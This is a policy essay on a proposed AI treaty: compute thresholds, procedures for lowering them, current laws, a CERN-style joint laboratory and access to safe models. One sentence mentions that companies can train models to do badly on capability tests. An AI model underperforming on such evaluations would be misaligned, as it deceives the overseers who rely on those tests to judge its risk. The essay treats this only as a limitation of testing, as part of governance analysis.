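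A nuclear bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are rare, difficult to make and impossible to copy. A trained AI model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy for almost nothing, and no inspector can take back every copy. Physics fixes the amount of uranium a bomb needs, while the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Uranium for power plants is also much less enriched than uranium for weapons, whereas the same AI model may help one user design a medicine and another design a poison.

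Supporters can answer that chips are the better parallel, because they are physical and few companies can make the best ones. Controlling chips can stop a developer from training a model but does much less about a model that already exists. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, also draws on past arms control for a treaty that would ban large training runs and restrict research. He admits that telling harmless AI work from dangerous work is difficult.

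The nuclear record therefore supports a weaker premise than the one in the press release. Treaties, even between enemies, can slow the spread of a dangerous technology. But nuclear weapons earn no revenue, and rivals have seldom given up a technology that each believes will make it richer and stronger.

### How soon, and how many states

Treaties take time, which is the main reason to begin early. The UN General Assembly called for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect nine years later. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task better than people by 2027. On that forecast, even a fast negotiation might finish too late. The forecast date for a 50% chance has since moved from 2047 to 2042.

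Researchers in general are also divided over the remedy. AI Impacts asked them which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In December 2024, 34% wanted faster progress, 34% slower and 29% unchanged, according to Portfolio. The share in favor of much slower progress had risen from 5% to 9%. The letter's signatories used researchers' fears to argue for limits on AI, but many researchers with those fears might not want the limits. However, 72% wanted more safety research, which the joint laboratory would provide, and creating a working group to draft a treaty would not commit anyone to a slowdown.

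The signatories also say the treaty's effect "hinges on widespread agreement", but a treaty could start without it. Very few countries had companies that could train the most advanced models in 2023. An agreement between the United States and China, with Britain and the countries that supply advanced chips and chip-making machines, would have covered nearly all of the largest training runs. These members could also have refused to sell chips to a country that let developers avoid the treaty's rules. Two rivals can set up some measures on their own, such as the emergency response plans and new communication channels in Miotti's draft treaty.

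A treaty among a few leading powers could probably work for several years, but they would have to use that time to bring in other countries on terms those countries could accept. As algorithms improve, more countries will be able to train dangerous models with fewer chips, and some of them will resent rules they had no part in writing. Many countries without nuclear weapons already have this complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose five recognized nuclear powers still have their weapons.

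## Global compute thresholds

A compute threshold has no effect until a treaty attaches a rule to it, and the letter leaves both the rule and the number open. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and a company wants to use twice that to train a model. What happens next depends on which of three rules applies:

- **Reporting.** The company must tell an authority about the training run, and perhaps share the results of its safety tests, but it doesn't need permission.
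- **Proof of safety.** The company may train or release the model only after convincing a regulator that it is safe.
- **Prohibition.** The company can't train the model at all, so the threshold is a compute cap.

The letter refers to "thresholds" in the plural, so a treaty could also combine these rules. A draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would require approval and monitoring above one threshold and ban training above a higher one.

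A badly chosen compute threshold can do more damage in a cap than in a reporting rule. If the threshold is ten times too low, a reporting rule only creates unnecessary paperwork, but a cap forbids useful, harmless models. If it is ten times too high, a reporting rule leaves governments unaware of a dangerous model, while a cap makes that model legal. So governments can accept a fairly rough number for reporting, but they need much better evidence to set a cap.

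### Why regulators count computation

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* favors limiting training compute rather than capability, mainly because developers may not discover that a model is dangerous until it is too late to contain it. Developers of large models plan their training runs carefully, so they know before they start roughly how much compute they will use.

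*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out a three-step case for using compute as a proxy for danger. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks. More capable models can do more harm, partly because people rely on them more. Each correlation is imperfect, so the link between compute and risk is weaker than any of them.

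*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much capability rises with training compute. It combines 1,324 test results from 179 models into a single scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Among models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same methods, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 points on average, or over a third of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But better methods and data add about 0.3 points every year with no increase in compute. Training compute is therefore a decent guide to the relative capability of models of the same age and design, but not of models built several years apart.

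Compute also has practical advantages. A data center's operator can estimate how much compute a customer has used without seeing the customer's data or code. Heim and Koessler estimate the hardware cost of a training run at about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶, so universities and most small companies would stay below a high threshold.

### How much compute known models used

Meta released Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, in April 2024. The company had trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives:

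6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At full speed, about 33,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips could do this much arithmetic in a week. The same calculation works for any model whose developer has published both numbers:

| Model | Year | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Falcon 180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
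| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

The phrase "used per token" matters for DeepSeek-V3 because this mixture-of-experts model has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small part of them for each token. An inspector who used the full number would get 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too much, and would wrongly place the model above a threshold of 10²⁵. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, criticizes existing rules for leaving this kind of detail open. A treaty could solve this particular problem with a short set of definitions.

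A bigger obstacle is that the leading American companies rarely publish either number for their best models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold per year. Scher and colleagues cite much lower estimates for two strong models that anyone can download, about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

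OpenAI's GPT-5 is more capable than its GPT-4.5, also from 2025, but probably took less compute to train. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model. At launch, it charged software developers $75 per million tokens of input for GPT-4.5 and $1.25 for GPT-5. Prices reflect more than size, but a 60-fold gap suggests that GPT-5 is a much smaller model, and a smaller model takes less compute to train unless the developer uses far more data. OpenAI had also found that training its models with reinforcement learning gave more benefit per FLOP, at the time, than a larger first stage of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers.

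Ho and colleagues nevertheless score GPT-5 at 2.65 and GPT-4.5 at 2.09. If the estimate is right, a compute cap set between the two models would have allowed GPT-5 while banning the weaker GPT-4.5.

### The lowering procedure

The simplest way to lower the threshold as the letter proposes would be to divide it every year by the annual gain in algorithmic efficiency. If that gain is a factor of *g*, the threshold after *t* years is the original number divided by *g*ᵗ. The table shows the results for a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP at several published rates. The last column uses Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices.

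| Gain per year | Basis for the rate | Cap after 1 year | Cap after 3 years | Cost of a run at that cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8× | Slow end of a 2024 estimate | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | $1.2 million |
| 3× | Middle of the same estimate, rounded | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ | $260,000 |
| 6× | Middle of a 2025 estimate | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²² | $32,000 |
| 16× | Low end of MIRI's range | 6.3 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²¹ | $1,700 |
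| 60× | High end of MIRI's range | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | $32 |

At 3× a year, the cap ends up close to the compute of GPT-3. At 6×, it's eight times lower. At 60×, one A100 chip running at full speed would reach it in less than two days, and no inspectorate could monitor every such chip. The choice of rate therefore determines whether the treaty applies to a few large companies or to almost anyone with a good computer.

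The familiar figure of 3× a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Using more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Several other estimates are similar. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a rate of 3.2× a year, which its source derived from the falling price of *using* models of a fixed quality. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed about 4× in 2025.

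The 2025 estimate of 6× comes from the capability scale described above, and its range is enormous, from 1× to 50×. The method explains why. Ho and colleagues calculated how much capability rises each year without extra compute, then worked out how much extra compute would have had the same effect:

annual gain = exp(Δb ÷ k) = exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Here Δb is the yearly rise in capability at constant compute, and k is the rise that comes from more compute. Since k divides a number inside an exponential, a small error in k changes the answer a great deal. The paper estimates k from only three families of four models each. Two of the families gave 4× and 5×, and the third gave 20×, which the paper describes as suspicious.

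MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers only models from 2023 to 2025, and includes improvements that developers make after the main training run. It tracks the models that match an existing capability with the least compute. This is arguably the right measure for a cap, which has to account for the least compute that could produce a dangerous model. But the rate comes from only two unusual years and may not last.

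Underestimating and overestimating the rate of efficiency improvement would not be equally serious. If efficiency improved 6× a year but the treaty assumed 3×, after three years developers could use eight times as much compute as intended. That would add about 0.35 points on the capability scale, or roughly eight months of progress at the recent pace. If the treaty never lowered the cap, the extra capability over the same three years would be about 0.9 points, most of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so even a cautious lowering procedure is much better than none. If the treaty instead assumed 6× when the true rate was 3×, the cap would become eight times stricter than governments had agreed to, and they might well abandon it.

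There's also some evidence that algorithmic progress has no single rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from small language models to see how much each contributed. The 2024 estimate implies a total gain of 22,000× between 2012 and 2023, but at small scales they could explain less than 100×. Most of the rest seems to come from two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and data.

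If that pattern continues, a rate measured on the largest models would be too high for a cap that has already fallen well below their training compute. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that efficiency may have grown largely because training runs kept getting larger. A treaty that stopped training runs from growing might slow algorithmic progress too, in which case the cap would not need to fall as fast. Scher and colleagues would slow algorithmic progress deliberately by restricting research on algorithms, which the letter does not propose.

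A smaller problem is the letter's wording. Its procedure for lowering the thresholds is meant to account for "algorithmic improvements", but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of the gains might come from better training data. Taken literally, the procedure would leave out those gains and lower the thresholds too slowly.

### Who would set the rate

The signatories don't name anyone to run this procedure. Most laws and draft treaties give the job to an official body. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists several examples. The EU can change its threshold through its own institutions, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI left the job to the Secretary of Commerce. In the draft by Miotti and Akash Wasil, member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. Heim and Koessler think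 regulators should check a threshold every couple of months.

A yearly conference would have to settle a technical dispute in which each side has money at stake. A country with many chips but mediocre algorithms benefits if the agreed rate of algorithmic progress is slow. The companies with the best algorithms know most about the true rate, but they have good reason to keep it secret because it reveals how far ahead they are. If the treaty required unanimity, any of these companies could persuade its government to block a change.

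The Montreal Protocol offers a partial solution. Expert panels report to its members, who can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers by a qualified majority vote that also binds those who voted against. An AI treaty could go further and lower the threshold automatically, at a modest rate such as halving each year, unless members vote for a different number. The threshold would then keep tightening even if members delayed a decision. The joint laboratory could measure progress independently by training test models each year, although small models might understate progress at larger scales.

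Heim and Koessler argue that a threshold should sometimes rise, for example if a few years of experience show that models of a certain size are harmless. They also argue that it should fall no faster than efficiency improves, because society may also get better at defending itself. Even a fixed threshold covers more companies as compute becomes cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. A regulator could struggle to examine them all, and lowering the threshold would add many more.

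This objection is strong against a threshold that triggers long safety reviews, but weaker against a cap, because models above a cap are banned and need no review. But the letter only provides for lowering thresholds. Its signatories presumably wanted to stop governments from weakening the treaty whenever a limit became inconvenient, but this also prevents governments from correcting a threshold that turns out to be too strict.

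### Models that don't fit the rule

#### A model older than the cap

A company could train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the cap fell by a factor of three each year, it would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year later, and the same model would exceed it.

It makes sense to judge each model by the cap in force when its developer trained it. Lowering the cap is meant to keep the permitted capability roughly constant, so an old model, built with older algorithms, should be no more capable than a new one just under the new cap. This works only if the cap falls at the rate that algorithms improve. If it falls too fast, newcomers can't match the models that established companies already have, which gives those companies a lasting advantage. Companies would also hurry to finish large training runs before each reduction. Developers can still improve an old model, so any further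 training should count toward its total and be subject to the newer cap.

#### Capability gained after the main training run

Most of a language model's training compute has traditionally gone into pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only this stage, because later training has usually added only about 1% to the total and many companies adapt the same model, which would make counting every version tedious. They acknowledge that later improvements could be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute, but they think such improvements are unlikely to let a model overtake others with far more pre-training.

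Their advice is now outdated. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. A treaty should count all training compute, as the EU's AI Act does. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), adapting a model to a new purpose typically takes less than 1% of its pre-training compute. A developer can therefore change what a model does without noticeably changing the total. The best available protection is to set the threshold about ten times lower than seems necessary.

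The compute used to run a model is harder to regulate. A model can often solve a harder problem if it generates more text before answering, or tries many answers and picks the best. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so Llama 3 70B would need 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to write a million tokens about one problem, which is a 45-millionth of its training compute. A treaty can't simply count all use toward the limit, because a harmless model with enough customers would eventually exceed it.

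*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this threatens the whole approach, since a model below the threshold could become as powerful as those above it. A threshold that covered computing at the time of use would depend on what people do with a model, which is much harder to check. But a model as good as GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times more computing on a problem. Someone also has to pay for each difficult answer, so adding computing at the time of use spreads dangerous abilities more slowly than a more capable model would.

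#### A small model trained on a large one's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on text from a larger "teacher". Training a student with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens written by Llama 3 70B takes about 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, and generating the text takes another 2.8 × 10²³. Neither figure includes the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Meta used to train the teacher, without which the student would be much worse.

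Distillation is less of a loophole under a cap than under a reporting or safety rule. A student model rarely surpasses its teacher by much, so if every teacher is below the cap, the students' capabilities will mostly stay within the range the cap allows. But developers could still distill more capable models trained before the treaty began or in a country that never joined. Under a reporting or safety rule, a student can have nearly the same abilities as its teacher without the same obligations. Lawmakers could extend those obligations to students of any model above the threshold. New York's legislature did this for students costing more than $5 million in the version of the state's RAISE Act that it passed in 2025.

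### Hooker's criticism, and a more modest use for thresholds

Hooker thinks compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her best evidence is that small models keep beating large ones. On a public leaderboard, the top score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

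This example is weaker than it looks because it compares parameters rather than compute. Meta trained its small model on far more text, so Falcon used only about five times as much compute (3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP against 7.2 × 10²³). Falcon was also seven months older. A fivefold error is serious for a cap because it could decide which products are legal, but it matters less when a threshold separates the few largest models from thousands of much smaller ones.

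Hooker's second argument, which is harder to answer, is that researchers can predict quite well how a model's loss will fall with more compute, but are bad at predicting which specific abilities will appear and at what scale. She points out that no government has justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. The signatories did not propose a number, so the diplomats drafting the treaty would have to pick one with the same lack of evidence.

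Her alternative is a moving threshold that selects the top 5 to 10% of each year's models, ranked on several measures. This suits a safety institute that can examine only a limited number of models. It would make a poor treaty limit because it would select the same share of models however dangerous they were. The threshold would also rise as the whole field advanced, and the letter is meant to prevent that advance.

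Heim and Koessler concede much of the criticism and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They defend thresholds only as a first filter, which regulators would use to find the few models worth testing. Regulators would impose expensive precautions only if the tests justified them, and a company could drop precautions that proved unnecessary. Alternatives such as capability tests track risk more closely, but regulators can't run them before training, and companies can train models to do badly on them.

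This is a convincing defense of reporting and a fairly good one of proof of safety, since the final decision in both depends on evidence about the model itself. Yoshua Bengio's condition in the press release, that companies show large systems to be safe, is close to proof of safety. The argument doesn't justify a cap, because under a cap the decision depends on compute alone. Defending a cap requires MIRI's further claim that testing comes too late because a sufficiently capable model could already be beyond control. A cap would also block a great many harmless models, because compute is a poor measure of risk. People who accept MIRI's claim will tolerate this, but for those who don't, it is a strong objection to a cap.

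### Thresholds in current law

On 30 October 2023, the same day the letter's organizers issued their press release, President Biden signed an executive order that set a compute threshold in the United States. Companies planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to notify the government, describe how they protected the model from theft, and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. As of July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, no company had officially reported a model above the general threshold.

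President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A week earlier, the Biden administration had issued an export rule that used the same 10²⁶ figure to control transfers of the most advanced models. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

California's legislature then passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have imposed safety duties on developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, with the same threshold. Developers of models above it must publish information about those models and report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold, as well as pre-training compute, and a state agency reviews the law's definitions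 annually. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach.

The EU has the broadest rule. Under its AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. A company can argue that its model is safe despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as risky. The threshold is therefore a starting point for judgment, much as Heim and Koessler recommend.

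Legislators have so far used compute thresholds to single out models for closer scrutiny, and none of these laws caps compute. The EU comes closest to requiring proof of safety, while the American rules mostly require reporting. The legal thresholds are also much higher than those in the proposals for international agreements that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, most of which start between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP.

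## The joint laboratory and access to safe models

The joint laboratory and access to safe models would give states and companies something in return for the compute thresholds, which mostly restrict them. The laboratory would let countries share in research that few of them could afford alone, and access would let them use good AI models without building any. More governments may accept a limit on training if they value these two offers highly.

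### How CERN works

European states founded CERN in 1954 to build particle accelerators that were too expensive for any one of them. In 2012, physicists used its best-known machine, the Large Hadron Collider, to find the Higgs boson.

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), a council of member states sets each country's share of the budget every three years, based on its recent national income. For 2026, CERN lists 25 member states and total contributions of 1.23 billion Swiss francs. Germany pays 20.4% of this, Britain 15.1%, France 13.0% and Estonia 0.2%. Each member has one vote, so the three largest contributors have three of the 25 votes, although they pay nearly half the budget.

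In return, the members' scientists use the machines and their companies win contracts. CERN tracks the contracts by dividing each country's share of supply contracts by its share of the budget, according to its *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses*. A country that pays 10% of the budget and wins 8% of the contracts scores 0.8, which counts as "poorly balanced". The Convention also keeps CERN out of military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them available. The staff may not take instructions from any government.

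The shared equipment carries over best to AI, since advanced AI research also needs hardware that most universities and many countries can't afford. According to an essay for Chatham House, a London policy institute, a data center can grow chip by chip, so an AI laboratory could expand much faster than a collider. The voting rule would be harder to copy. The United States would owe the largest contribution under CERN's formula, and Congress seems unlikely to pay it for a vote equal to Estonia's.

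CERN also has no commercial rivals, whereas AI companies are far ahead of any public laboratory. According to *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, Microsoft was spending $19 billion a quarter on data centers in 2024. That is more than ten times what CERN's members contribute in a year.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is a closer political precedent. Its seven members, which include the United States, China, Russia and the EU, have kept the project going through some years of very bad relations. But an AI laboratory on ITER's schedule would be useless, because the members signed the agreement in 2006 and don't expect to begin research with the reactor until 2034.

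### Three kinds of laboratory

The phrase "CERN for AI" covers at least three different institutions:

- **A research-only laboratory** studies how to make AI systems safe. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which Bengio co-wrote a few months before he signed the letter, calls this an AI Safety Project. It would have a lot of computing power of its own, and it would study the leading models under agreements with their developers.
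- **A developing laboratory** also builds advanced models, alongside private companies. Bengio and his co-authors discuss a version of this too, a Frontier AI Collaborative that would develop or acquire advanced models and spread access to them.
- **An exclusive laboratory** is the only institution allowed to build models above some threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found this design in several proposals, including a "Multinational AGI Consortium" that alone could train models above 10²⁴ FLOP. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Bilge's own draft treaty, TAISC, includes an exclusive laboratory as well.

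The letter describes its laboratory as "a cooperative platform for safe AI development and safety research". This wording covers both a laboratory that only does safety research and one that builds models. It leaves open whether the laboratory would have a monopoly.

The letter's compute thresholds would complicate a monopoly for the joint laboratory, because they apply to the compute used to train "any given AI model", which, read literally, includes the laboratory's own models. If the thresholds were caps, the treaty would need to exempt the laboratory explicitly. The name "CERN for AI Safety" also suggests a narrower role. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses that name for a project to understand and control the behavior of AI systems, and "CERN for Frontier AI" for a project to train the most advanced models.

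A research-only laboratory would not stop or slow the race the signatories wanted to prevent, but it might make the race less dangerous. A developing laboratory could supply models to countries that have none, but it would also be one more competitor. An exclusive laboratory could end the race above its threshold if the great powers agreed to close down their own most advanced projects, a far larger concession than the other two options would require.

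### An idea that began with machine reading

Gary Marcus, one of the letter's signatories, proposed a CERN for AI in a 2017 *New York Times* article. He thought university laboratories were too small for the hardest problems and corporate ones too focused on things like placing advertisements. He wanted an international mission to teach machines to read, with results that belonged to everyone. He argued that real progress in AI was too slow, and the article doesn't discuss safety.

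At first, few others supported Marcus's idea of a CERN for AI. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) describes him as its single advocate, although two groups of researchers had published open letters calling for European AI networks. Meanwhile, private companies undercut his original argument by building machines that read well without one. One of these companies was OpenAI, which Marcus had called tiny, with a staff of about 50.

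By 2023, supporters of a joint laboratory were arguing that companies probably do less safety research than society needs, because it benefits everyone, including their competitors. The Chatham House essay lists reliability tests and auditing tools for models among the things a public laboratory could supply. Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, argued that an international institution could do safety research in a controlled setting and without a profit motive.

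In Europe, the idea then became industrial policy. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. Juijn and colleagues, at a Brussels think tank, estimated that a competitive version would need 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" at no more than five sites, 3,000 staff and about €31.5 billion over three years. The laboratory would develop AI itself, and its main mission would be trustworthy AI. In a follow-up, *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki suggested that it sell its models and pay dividends to participating countries and companies.

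By October 2026, European institutions had funded or announced several pieces of this, but nothing like the whole:

- In June 2026, the Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA to build an open model with 400 billion parameters in all 24 official EU languages. The prize was up to 2.5% of the capacity of the EU's shared supercomputers for one year, according to the newsletter *Sovereign Compute*.
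- In July it invited bids for large data centers, as reported in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Governments would provide up to €10 billion and private investors at least €20 billion. But the Commission could commit only about €1 billion of its own share at that point, and the first sites would open in mid-2028, according to Tiền Phong's *7 siêu nhà máy AI trị giá hơn 30 tỷ euro*, a Vietnamese news report.
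- European countries also agreed to set up a public-private European Future AI Lab for advanced models, with over €1 billion to start and an expected opening in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

The gigafactories together would cost about as much as the laboratory in Juijn and colleagues' plan, but they aren't a laboratory. Private operators would run up to seven of them and sell computing power to cover the running costs. The Future AI Lab is closer to the proposed laboratory, but with about a thirtieth of the money. CERN has also begun to work on AI, though for physics rather than safety. It is developing a large model with the French company Mistral, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*.

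None of these projects is the laboratory proposed in the letter, because they are European rather than global, no treaty limits what they may build, and their main purpose is to help Europe catch up. A group that includes the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants to go further and give Europe 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, according to Stanciuc (2026) in The Next Web. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes a partnership of allied governments and companies, led by the United States. Unlike the original CERN, which helped former enemies work together after a war, these projects mostly help allies compete with everyone else.

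### Objections to a joint laboratory

#### Safety research can make AI more capable

In a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it so that AI systems would do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The technique then helped make ChatGPT a very successful product.

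A joint laboratory would spread discoveries like this to all its members. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) raises this concern, and adds that leading companies might do less safety research if a public body did it for them. As remedies, it proposes strict rules on membership and information security, and joint appointments for researchers from the companies.

The laboratory could also favor work that improves people's control of AI more than it improves AI's abilities, such as tests for dangerous abilities. It couldn't always tell the two apart in advance. But if a discovery doubled the efficiency of training, the treaty's members could halve the threshold under the letter's procedure for lowering it. They could do this only if a threshold were already in force, so the objection is much stronger against a laboratory that governments set up without a treaty.

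#### Openness conflicts with security

CERN can publish everything because results such as the mass of the Higgs boson can do little harm, but some of an AI laboratory's results would be worth stealing. Juijn and colleagues propose two tiers of security. Most research would be in the lower tier, which would be fairly open but protected against amateurs and ordinary hackers. The most capable models and the most sensitive results would be in an upper tier that could resist criminal syndicates and most standard operations by leading state cyber agencies. The upper tier would not reliably stop such an agency from stealing something it badly wanted, so they expect that security might have to rise later.

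The plan makes sense for a European laboratory that wants to keep out foreign spies, but in a laboratory that included the United States and China, the spies could be on the staff. A clause in CERN's Convention lets a member withhold any information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security. In AI, both governments could apply that clause to nearly everything useful.

The best approach is to share only what each side wants the other to have. Americans are safer if Chinese systems stay under human control, and Chinese people are safer if American systems do. Research on preventing loss of control therefore suits a joint laboratory, but research on building stronger models doesn't. This is a good reason to prefer the research-only design, at least among rivals.

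#### One laboratory concentrates power

This objection applies mainly to an exclusive laboratory. There is a serious safety argument for having only one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that each additional developer of advanced models may bring large risks, in which case protecting one institution is easier than protecting ten. But whoever controlled that institution would control the most powerful AI in the world, and if its researchers misunderstood some danger, no competitor with a different approach could point it out.

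Juijn and colleagues would reduce the second problem by running between 3 and 10 separate research programs. On the first problem, according to the Chatham House paper, CERN's council keeps any one state from abusing its position by giving each state an equal vote. The council also suspended Russia's observer status in 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But voting rules would do little if the country hosting the computers ignored the rules and sent in soldiers. CERN never needed much protection against this because a collider wouldn't help a country win a war.

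#### The laboratory would be behind the companies

A research-only laboratory wouldn't own the most capable models, so it would need companies to share them, along with secrets about how they work. Some research on how models work internally can use older models. The Chatham House paper raises the concern that safety researchers who leave companies for a public laboratory would see less of what is happening, and it questions whether voluntary promises of access will mean much without legal force. A treaty could oblige companies to give the laboratory access, which is a stronger reason for putting the laboratory in a treaty than any the letter gives.

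Funding is a worse problem for a laboratory that develops AI. If Germany paid the same share as it does at CERN, it would owe about €6.4 billion over three years for the laboratory that Juijn and colleagues describe. It would probably owe more, because Britain and Switzerland, which help fund CERN, are not in the EU. In 2024 the German research ministry said it couldn't afford €4–5 billion for CERN's next collider, according to Research Professional News' *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe's nuclear research organisation*.

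### Why access might slow a race

The letter's third component, "Safe APIs", is remote access to models that stay on the provider's computers. Each request includes a key that identifies the user's account, so the provider can refuse the request, record it or cancel the key.

Companies already sold access to AI models in most countries when the letter came out, so a treaty would add something only if it guaranteed that access, made it cheaper or extended it to countries the companies don't serve. The hope is that countries with good access would have less reason to race to develop AI.

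A hypothetical country could build its own advanced model, which would bring economic benefits worth 10 points and cost 6 points. Using a foreign model through an API would bring benefits worth 7 points, since safety limits would restrict the model's abilities, and cost 1 point. With neither option, the country would get 0 points.

| Situation | Build a model | Rely on access | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
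| No access on offer | 10 − 6 = 4 | 0 | Build |
| Guaranteed access | 10 − 6 = 4 | 7 − 1 = 6 | Access |
| Guaranteed access, but its own model would also bring a military advantage worth 5 | 10 + 5 − 6 = 9 | 7 − 1 = 6 | Build |
| Access with a 30% risk that the provider cuts it off | 10 − 6 = 4 | 0.7 × 7 − 1 = 3.9 | Build |

Guaranteed access changes the country's decision because it provides most of the benefits for much less money. If the country also wants a military advantage, access is no longer enough. Even free access would be worth only 7, compared with 9 for building. A more generous API wouldn't help much either, because the other side can use the same API, so it gives the country no advantage. In this example, any military benefit above 2 is enough to make the country build.

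A modest risk of losing access has the same effect, because the country relies on access only if it believes it has more than a 5/7 (about 71%) chance of keeping it.

The numbers are invented, but Europe's recent behavior fits the case of unreliable access quite well. European companies can buy access to leading American models, yet European governments are paying to develop their own. Telecompaper describes the Future AI Lab as part of an effort to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, warned that Europe could become "totally dependent" on foreign models, as Reddel and Pataki report. Commercial access has not removed Europe's desire to build its own models. A treaty guarantee might, but only if governments believed it.

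The example leaves out the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. Both already have leading developers, so they would mostly provide access rather than receive it. Scholefield and colleagues note that sharing benefits could appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market, but their companies are already competing for that market. A country with unreliable electricity and few programmers gains little from an API, and it wasn't going to join the race anyway. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* similarly doubts that access to models is the best way to help poorer societies.

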